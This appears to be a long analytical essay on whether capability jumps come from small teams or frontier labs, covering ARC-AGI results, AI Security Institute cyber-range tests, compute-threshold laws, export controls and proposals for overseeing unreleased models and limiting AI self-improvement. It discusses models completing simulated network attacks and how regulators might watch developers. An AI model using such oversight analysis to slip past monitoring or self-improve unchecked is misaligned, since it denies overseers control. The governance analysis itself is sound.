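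DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had already built a cluster of 10,000 A100 chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that the two companies had access to about 50,000 newer ones. The R1 paper lists nearly 200 authors. DeepSeek had far fewer staff than OpenAI or Google, but with perhaps 200 people and its own large clusters, it was about the smallest organisation that could reasonably count as a large lab rather than a small team.

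The R1 paper also offers evidence on whether a truly small group could have come first. When DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter model, the model solved 47% of the competition problems. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model on written solutions from the larger R1, it solved 72.6%.

Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley soon reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle for about $30, using a model with 3 billion parameters. A model with half a billion parameters learned only to guess. So a few students could show that the method worked once they knew what to look for and had a good enough starting model, both of which had become available only recently.

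### The tiny puzzle-solving models

The most striking results from small teams in 2025 were on ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by François Chollet. The first two versions consist of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the first version easy, but language models scored very poorly on it for a long time.

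In June 2025 Sapient, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It had only 27 million parameters, and Sapient reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1. Its design, loosely inspired by the brain, paired a slow module for planning with a fast one for details. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, examined the claim in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those from the harder ARC-AGI-2.

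The two-speed design contributed little to the result. When ARC Prize replaced it with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, without tuning the settings, the score came within about 5 percentage points of the original. An outer loop, in which the model feeds its answer back into itself and revises it, helped much more. A single revision added 13 points. Training with revisions mattered more than revising during the test.

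HRM can't attempt a new puzzle without further training. When it answers, it receives a label for the puzzle in place of the puzzle's examples, so it must already have trained on those examples with that label. HRM still scored 31% when ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out 560 other tasks. This was legitimate because the answers stayed hidden, but HRM was mostly learning each test puzzle's rule separately.

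*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). The paper's only author worked at Samsung's laboratory in Montréal, so this was a team of one inside an enormous company. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best ARC-AGI-1 result was still much higher, at over 75%, from a costly preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists TRM as the first-place paper.

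Some of the doubts about HRM also apply to TRM. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM solved nothing when given a blank or random puzzle label. Voting among 1,000 answers accounted for nearly 11 points of the score, and TRM reached most of its accuracy at the first step of recursion. Vakde, an independent programmer, then got about the same result without TRM's design. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small Transformer that reached 44% on the public puzzles after training from scratch for an hour and a half on one gaming GPU.

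By late 2026 these models had spread to more kinds of puzzle but hadn't become general reasoners. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) review many successors in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, and the best solve more than 99% of a set of very hard Sudokus. Their own version, which they tested only on puzzles and mazes, beats TRM by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 but by only 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2. Small models trained from scratch have kept improving, however. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard that year.

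Two people, Case and Danger, took a more radical approach in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program has no neural network and searches for short rules that explain each puzzle. It scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. Byrnes expects this sort of cheap method from outside the mainstream to matter, but so far this one has produced a respectable score on one test and no sudden jump in capability.

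### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

The third version of the test, launched in March 2026, replaces grid puzzles with small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on completing levels in about as few actions as a person would need.

Frontier models began at 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard setup and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November.

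Whether September's result was a discontinuity depends heavily on the assumed trend. Between March and July the record rose by roughly 2.1 points a month. On a straight line, Astra was two years early:

(62.7 − 7.8) / 2.1 − 2 ≈ 24 months

But the record had also multiplied about fifteenfold in three and a half months. Another eightfold rise at that rate would take 2.7 months, so by that measure Astra came less than one month early. Two earlier data points are too few to establish either curve. Even the larger figure is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, though the jump would feel sudden to anyone planning around the July score.

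The software around a model, often called a harness, also greatly affects its results. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's surprise at GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old messages raised the score on public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output, according to *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

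An outside team of eleven went much further in July. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, introduced Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened, and use it to plan. Schema scored 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 99% with two of Anthropic's models, without any changes to the models. The scores are somewhat flattering, because the team could study the public games in advance and, after a poor result, reran the game with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. Still, this small team got a near-perfect result from existing models more than a month before OpenAI released Astra.

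Astra reached 99.9% on hidden games when ARC Prize let it keep its reasoning and summarise old messages. GPT-5.6 Sol got 38.3% in July with a very similar setup, so most of the difference between the two scores probably came from the newer model. The Next Web's headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), is therefore only half right. ARC Prize also observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact symbolic rules, which is much of what Schema makes a model do. It is unknown whether OpenAI borrowed this from outside work or the ability arose in training.

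No single lab kept the lead for long. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard setup, beating both Astra models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the same setup but 97.5% when it could carry its reasoning forward.

ARC Prize also ran contests in 2026 that allowed little hardware and no internet access, which ruled out the large labs' closed models. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, compared with the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. Tufa Labs, a small company, won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, although the games and setups differed.

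*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another top entry, which ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on four modest chips. To make it fit, the entrant removed parts of the network and stored the rest at very low precision. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than a single idea. Tufa Labs, which had earlier used a smaller Qwen model, told ARC Prize that its gains came from better base models and the ability to process images, not from hand-built tools. Both entrants used few chips of their own, but they relied on models that Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, had trained.

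### A cyber range and a famous proof

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. On one of these networks, a complete attack takes 32 steps. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. A moderate rise in the average was enough to produce the first complete attacks.

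Tests of multi-step attacks exaggerate sudden change, because a single failed step can spoil the whole attack. A model with a 95% chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps would complete about 19% of its attempts (0.95^32). If its chance per step rose to 99.5%, it would complete about 85%.

The contrast was even sharper on AISI's hardest network. The institute reported in December 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run. The models ran without safeguards, faced no active defenders and, because of a setup error, began with more access than intended. The change from Sol to Astra looks smaller, but still large, on more finely graded tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reported that success rose from 17% to 39% on hard challenges and from 14% to 63% on easy ones, though neither model solved any in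 the top category.

These results also exceeded expectations. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models soon exceeded the revised projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees cyber ability as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, so no particular invention seems to be responsible. That favours the organisations training the best general models. Open models were 6 to 10 months behind in AISI's 2025 tests and then narrowed the gap, but AISI cautions that they may not match the most recent jumps.

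The AI-written proofs of 2026 are harder to attribute to either small teams or large labs. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and few would have predicted a proof in November 2026. Faisal credits it to Levent Alpöge working with Claude. Faisal also mentions OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had already settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines.

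The Riemann proof has a single author, but measured by compute it belongs to Anthropic, because Claude could only be produced through very large training runs. An individual with access to a frontier model can now do work that once needed a whole research community, so the number of people involved is no longer a good measure of the resources used. The lab still controls access to the model and can try the same problems first with stronger internal models.

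### Small companies with large budgets

Some new AI companies have few staff and a lot of money. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. By April 2025 it had around 20 employees and had raised about $3 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025.

At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, $1 billion pays for 500 million hours. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, the total at full speed is:

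500 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP

At full speed, this budget would buy 90 times the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used for GPT-4. In practice, training happens at well below full speed, and a company must also pay for experiments. Even so, a 20-person team with this budget is small only in headcount.

None of these companies had produced any of the advances in the table. Thinking Machines' first product, Tinker, helped customers adapt open models that others had trained. Safe Superintelligence had planned from the start to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Its silence is therefore weak evidence about its progress, because it would look much the same from outside whether it was ahead or stuck.

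The founders of these small companies had learned their methods in large labs. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) traces about 60 leading people through some 40 organisations, with OpenAI at the centre. Besides Murati, the founding group at Thinking Machines included three people who had led or optimised the later training of GPT-4o, and John Schulman, who did much to develop training from human feedback. If the company made a breakthrough in that kind of training, it would be reasonable to credit its small staff with the final step and OpenAI with much of the preparation.

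Anthropic is the clearest case of founders bringing methods from an old company to a new one. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. They included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and his co-authors Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Fletcher and Khan note that Kaplan's work on scaling then guided both companies. Anthropic started with a small staff, but it became a frontier lab by raising billions of dollars for compute and hiring on a large scale, so it is weak evidence that a group can reach the frontier and remain small.

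Researchers also move back to large labs. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, the three GPT-4o specialists, returned from Thinking Machines to OpenAI in January 2026, after about 15 months. Fletcher and Khan suggest that OpenAI's resources may have drawn them back, but also consider a better offer or trouble at Thinking Machines. Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI and returned in 2024. Such moves can bring knowledge gained in a small company to a large lab without anyone publishing it.

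These moves may spread existing methods better than they create new ones. Fletcher and Khan argue that people in the network explore a narrow range of designs because so many of them share the same training. They see Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which he founded after leaving Meta in January 2026, as perhaps the most significant attempt at something different. The lab still draws on his decade at Meta, one of the largest companies in the field.

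### The cases nobody hears about

People who remember AlexNet can easily forget the many small projects that led nowhere. Contests are unusual because they record the losers too. According to Faisal, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the two ARC contests of 2026, and only four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Even if only half the teams entered that contest, about one in a thousand succeeded. The winners show that a team with few chips could reach that score, but any particular team's odds may still have been very poor.

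Publicity can also exaggerate what small teams achieve, because a tiny model that beats a much larger one on a single test makes a good story even when it can do nothing else. Posts about HRM had received over 4 million views before ARC Prize published its analysis, which attracted far less excitement than the original claim.

Large labs also have hidden failures, and they have more control over what outsiders see. OpenAI published its better ARC-AGI-3 setup after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored badly on the official one. Labs do sometimes disclose alarming results. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the highest in its safety rules, but it still chose when to disclose this and which details to include. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complains that enthusiasts got early access while sceptics did not, and that OpenAI had revealed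 little about how the system works.

Secrecy can distort these histories, as it distorts citation counts. The press reported on an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* in November 2023, ten months before o1 came out. A university group that published a working version in between would have received credit for the invention.

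## What training-compute rules see, and how small developers can be watched

Publications and press coverage don't reliably show what a developer has built, so several governments have tied developers' duties to the amount of computation used in training, which is harder to hide. A developer can estimate this amount before training begins from the planned sizes of the model and its training data. A rule based on capabilities can't apply that early because the model doesn't yet exist to be tested.

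Besides the visibility of large clusters and the small number of chip suppliers, Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for basing rules on compute. Suppliers can deny someone chips, and compute is easy to measure and report, so outsiders can check the figures.

### Thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test and secure the model, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

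The developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than the figure suggests. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Most small projects study or adapt existing models, so the main duties stay with the original developer.

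California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All of them must publish basic information about each new model they release and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

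New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also has a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature originally passed also covered some cheaper models distilled from a frontier model.

Neither state's rules depend on how many people a developer employs. A company like Safe Superintelligence, which has plenty of money but no product, could cross the compute threshold but would have only California's lighter duties, because it has little or no revenue.

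The thresholds are easier to compare with earlier training runs when expressed as rental costs. The table gives these costs on the assumption that H100 chips rent for $2 an hour and always run at full speed.

| Training run or threshold | FLOP | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| The most that Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to need | 2 × 10^22 | $11,000 |
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | $170,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $1.8 million |
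| EU threshold | 10^25 | $5.6 million |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | $11 million |
| California and New York threshold | 10^26 | $56 million |

Real runs take more chip-hours than this calculation gives, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1, took about three times as many. Even so, its training used only a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold.

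### Thresholds as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the threshold as an initial filter. More training compute usually means a more capable model, and the figure is easy to calculate, so regulators can use it to decide which models to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler think the safety measures a developer must take should depend on tests of the model and estimates of the risk, not on compute alone.

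Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, is more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to be useful. One example is Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023, which Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. The usual formula gives their training compute:

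Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion parameters × 3.5 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The better model used about a fifth as much compute. Hooker would prefer thresholds that are updated as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

If a training-compute filter flags a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary testing, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody does the testing. Heim and Koessler's defence works well for the first kind of mistake. Hooker's criticism is hard to answer for the second, which is the mistake the filter would make if a team with little compute produced a sudden jump in capability.

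One partial remedy is a lower threshold for dangerous fields. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Even the lower threshold was more than ten times the compute used to train AlphaFold 2's final model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

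Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better methods. If today's methods are ten times as efficient as those of a reference year, a run of 10^24 FLOP counts as 10^25. But the efficiency factor is hard to agree on. Gundlach and colleagues' highest estimate of the efficiency gain up to 2023 is 74 times their lowest, so two regulators could reasonably assign the same model very different counts.

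### How fast a threshold erodes

A fixed threshold loses force as methods improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that Barnett cites, the time before a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes only 10^25 is:

log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

If methods improve only 1.5-fold a year, it is:

log 10 / log 1.5 ≈ 5.7 years

A capability that requires 10^26 FLOP when New York's law takes effect in January 2027 would therefore require 10^25 FLOP by early 2029 at the faster rate, or by late 2032 at the slower one.

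The right rate depends on how much compute a developer has. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 20-fold over a decade for models trained with 10^16 FLOP, or 1.35-fold a year. Forethought puts it at 155-fold over eight years for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP, or about 1.9-fold a year, and at 3.5-fold a year for a developer whose compute grew along with that of leading models. A rate of 1.5 is therefore a reasonable guess for a small group that trains its own models from scratch, and a rate of 3 suits a lab working close to the threshold.

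The difference greatly affects forecasts of what small groups will be able to do. Eight H100s at full speed perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in a year, which is 1/400 of the American thresholds. Those eight chips could produce a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today after about 5.5 years at the faster rate and nearly 15 years at the slower one. If each dollar also buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, the waits shorten to about 4.4 and 9 years.

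These estimates don't apply to groups that start from someone else's model. Small groups will often get a capability soonest by adapting or imitating a large lab's model, whose training run may well have been above the threshold.

As developers buy more compute each year, a fixed threshold covers more companies and more routine products. This will create pressure to raise the threshold, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year.

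### Caps on compute

A government could also limit compute outright. Barnett considers a cap on operations, such as 10^21 FLOP per month, and a cap on the hardware that a developer may own. A hardware cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s, for example, would allow 5 H100s.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, since about half of the 36 techniques in the inventory, including the Transformer, could have been developed under even a very strict cap. If the compute needed to develop a technique keeps growing, looser caps, still 10 to 100 times below the compute developers used for frontier models in 2025, could start to matter by 2028.

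Barnett considers it plausible that strong caps, by making compute scarce, would also push researchers towards methods that need less of it, both to develop and to use. Caps that slow large, visible projects would then encourage small ones that regulators can't see. Partly for this reason, Barnett suggests combining caps with other legal measures.

If Byrnes is right that a single gaming GPU could train a human-level system, hardly any cap on compute would help. A limit of five H100s would slow the kind of run Byrnes expects but wouldn't prevent it, and it would disrupt a lot of ordinary science. A reporting threshold low enough to include an $11,000 run would have to cover tens of thousands of groups. Regulators who take this scenario seriously would need to pay attention to ideas and people as well as hardware.

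### Cloud customers and chip owners

Small developers often rent their chips, so cloud companies are well placed to notice an unusually large job. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Industry groups objected to the cost and warned that foreign customers would go elsewhere.

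Sastry and colleagues also discuss reports from cloud providers, and technology that would let a provider check what kind of job a customer is running without reading the customer's data. They warn that such monitoring could threaten personal privacy or leak trade secrets, and they recommend exempting small-scale compute. This exemption would protect students and start-ups, but it would also limit the checks to groups that use a lot of compute. The checks might detect a 20-person company with a billion-dollar budget but not a 20-person university group with a few servers.

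A registry of AI chips would show who owns the hardware and roughly where it is. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips, so a registry of these chips would leave out the gaming GPUs in Byrnes's scenario. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has argued that building remote shut-off switches or hidden access into chips would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit. Simple location checks need not include either. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills.

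The US government has extended its chip export controls to cover remote access. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or several other countries. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries (BIS, 2026).

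The legal analysis in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800:

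12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At full speed, 760 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about five months. The rule therefore covers projects of roughly the same size as the EU's law, although it is based on hardware capacity instead of total operations. Few academic projects come close to the threshold. DeepSeek would have been well above it with the 2,048 chips it used to train V3.

Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. The public can comment until 19 January. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also formally removes most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including export controls on the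 weights of advanced models, which the government had already stopped enforcing.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The estimate comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete cut-off, but the rule allows smaller amounts of compute and offers licences for larger ones.

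Barnett argues that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for the experiments. This is compatible with Moonshot's estimate. A lab with fewer chips may keep producing ideas at nearly the same rate but take longer to turn them into large models. If so, chip controls would be much better at delaying a jump that needs scaling than at preventing the idea behind it.

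### Models, publications and people

Evaluators can test a released model without knowing how much compute went into it. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from DeepSeek, which had no duty to submit them. Testing public models intrudes little on researchers' privacy, but it happens only after release. If a model's weights are freely available, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than two million, far too many to test, so evaluators have to choose among them, perhaps by popularity or by the developer's own claims.

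Contests give small teams a reason to come forward. Thousands entered the ARC contests, and the hidden puzzles let ARC Prize check claims like Sapient's within weeks. This approach is cheap and works for general reasoning, but it would be a bad way to look for dangerous abilities, because a prize for building a better cyberweapon would encourage people to build one.

Publications are the obvious place to look for a new method, particularly if Byrnes is right that researchers outside the mainstream publish their toy models openly. Reading papers takes little effort, but it is hard to tell which ones matter, and neither disruption scores nor peer review has proved good at identifying them. It would be more practical for specialists to reproduce a few surprising results each year and test whether the benefit grows with scale. However, researchers might publish less if they thought an interesting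 result would lead to an inspection.

Hiring and fundraising can reveal a different kind of small developer. Outsiders knew about Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines from the start because of their founders' reputations and the money they raised. An unknown student wouldn't attract that attention. Governments can also do harm by watching individual researchers. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, investigated scientists' links with China, among other things. The department ended it after complaints that it had created an impression of bias against people of Chinese descent and discouraged scientific work.

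People inside a project may know about a jump before anybody else. California's law protects employees of frontier developers who work on safety and report a catastrophic danger, and the largest developers must offer them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Reporting of this kind needs no surveillance of other researchers, although it can expose trade secrets and strain trust among colleagues. It also works better in large organisations. Suppose that each person who knows about a danger has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. With 500 such people, at least one report is almost certain. With five, the chance is about 10%:

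1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.10

The true figure for a small team could be lower still, since five friends who founded a company together are hardly independent.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that regulators attach duties to companies instead of models, for example based on how much a company spends on AI research. A company would then have to manage its risks even if its next important advance was a training method, or software around an existing model, that never crossed a compute threshold. The approach would cover well-funded companies with few employees. It would deliberately exempt university groups and hobbyists, which protects their research and privacy but does not help detect a jump in capability among them. Its main advantage is that regulators could examine what large labs do before they release anything.

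### Unreleased models in large labs

Compute thresholds also leave gaps in the oversight of the largest labs. A regulator may know that a lab has completed an enormous training run but little about what the model can do or how the lab uses it. The EU's duties apply mainly to models that developers put on the European market. California's summaries of internal risks cover more, but the developers write them.

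Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a US law on frontier AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, through a defined administrative process.
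- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with "roughly employee-like access".
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One form would be a waiting period before a much more capable model could help develop the next.
- Legislation would moderate the pace of progress across the whole industry.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the waiting period might be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait and postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

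Embedded evaluators could learn about a secret method or an unexpected result months before the public, which nobody could do by counting operations. Their usefulness will depend on what they are allowed to disclose, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought considerable control over that. The proposals would do little to monitor small teams, because they apply to frontier companies.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) goes further in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposing an amendment that would bar a lab from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Without such a rule, Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because the work of preparing a release slows research and a lab close to superintelligence would have more to gain from getting there first than from selling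 its current model. Patel also argues that if a lab considers a model too dangerous for the public, it shouldn't trust that model to develop more powerful AI.

The amendment would give outsiders much earlier warning of a jump. It would also let small teams work with models close to the frontier, as the developers of Schema did. But a lab that can contain a model on its own computers might still be unable to stop some of its millions of users from misusing it after release. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already believe their strongest internal models are unsafe to release. Patel's rule would prevent the labs from building on those models, which Patel would probably see as a benefit.

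Critics doubt that the leading companies should have so much influence over the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, and had acknowledged in his essay that people accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, that is, of wanting rules that would protect it from competitors.

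David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, made that accusation against the November proposals. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. They add that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that people can download and modify.

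Whether Sacks is right depends mostly on where the law sets its compute threshold. If tests, audits and evaluators cost a company $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of a $10 billion budget but half of a $20 million one. A start-up with $20 million could not afford to reach the American threshold, however, because a run of 10^26 FLOP costs at least $56 million in chips alone. The objection is weak at that level, provided that the law doesn't treat every customised version of a large model as a new frontier model. It would be strong if legislators lowered the threshold far enough to include small teams. Rules as demanding as Amodei's are therefore a poor way to watch small developers, who would need something much lighter, such as occasional tests of what they release.

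Sacks prefers to rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that strict European rules of this kind start on 9 December. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Liability applies to developers with any amount of compute and requires no monitoring in advance. However, it relies on the threat of having to pay, and a five-person team could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

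## Forecasting AI takeoff when the source of a jump is uncertain

Forecasts of how fast AI will advance and who will be ahead depend on how the next jump arrives. A frontier lab may have the idea and scale it up itself. A small team may publish an idea that large labs scale up within months. Or a small team may produce the jump on its own, with few staff and little compute. In the starting case of the attempts model described earlier, these routes account for 5, 7 and 3 of the 15 jumps, respectively, but those numbers were invented.

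### How takeoff models treat ideas

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework was one of the first formal models of takeoff. It is based on effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra chips. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of all work, including AI research, which raises efficiency further. The model treats ideas as a quantity that rises smoothly with research effort.

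Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the feedback more explicitly. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, so that it can help with the search. With the number of researchers and chips held constant, progress keeps accelerating by itself if:

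direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1% increase. In an invented example, the direct effect is 0.4, the effect of efficiency on capability is 0.8 and the effect of capability on research is 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so progress slows unless people add more researchers or chips. If the effect of capability on research rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12 and progress speeds up.

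Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. The actual increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15% to a factor of 4. They say the 9% figure appears to be rising, but that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

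Their basic model, like Davidson's, assumes everyone has the same level of algorithmic efficiency, so it can't represent one lab keeping a method secret or a student discovering something that nobody else understands. A forecaster can add a sudden jump in efficiency by hand, but the model gives no reason to expect one in any particular year.

Models of this kind can also hide uneven progress in the past. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That averages about 2.5-fold a year, but the average would be the same whether progress was steady or came in a few large steps.

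### A jump inside a frontier lab

The best recent evidence for this route is the pretraining record that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. Pachocki argues that labs should share such figures so that they can agree on safety limits.

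The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect model would score 0.

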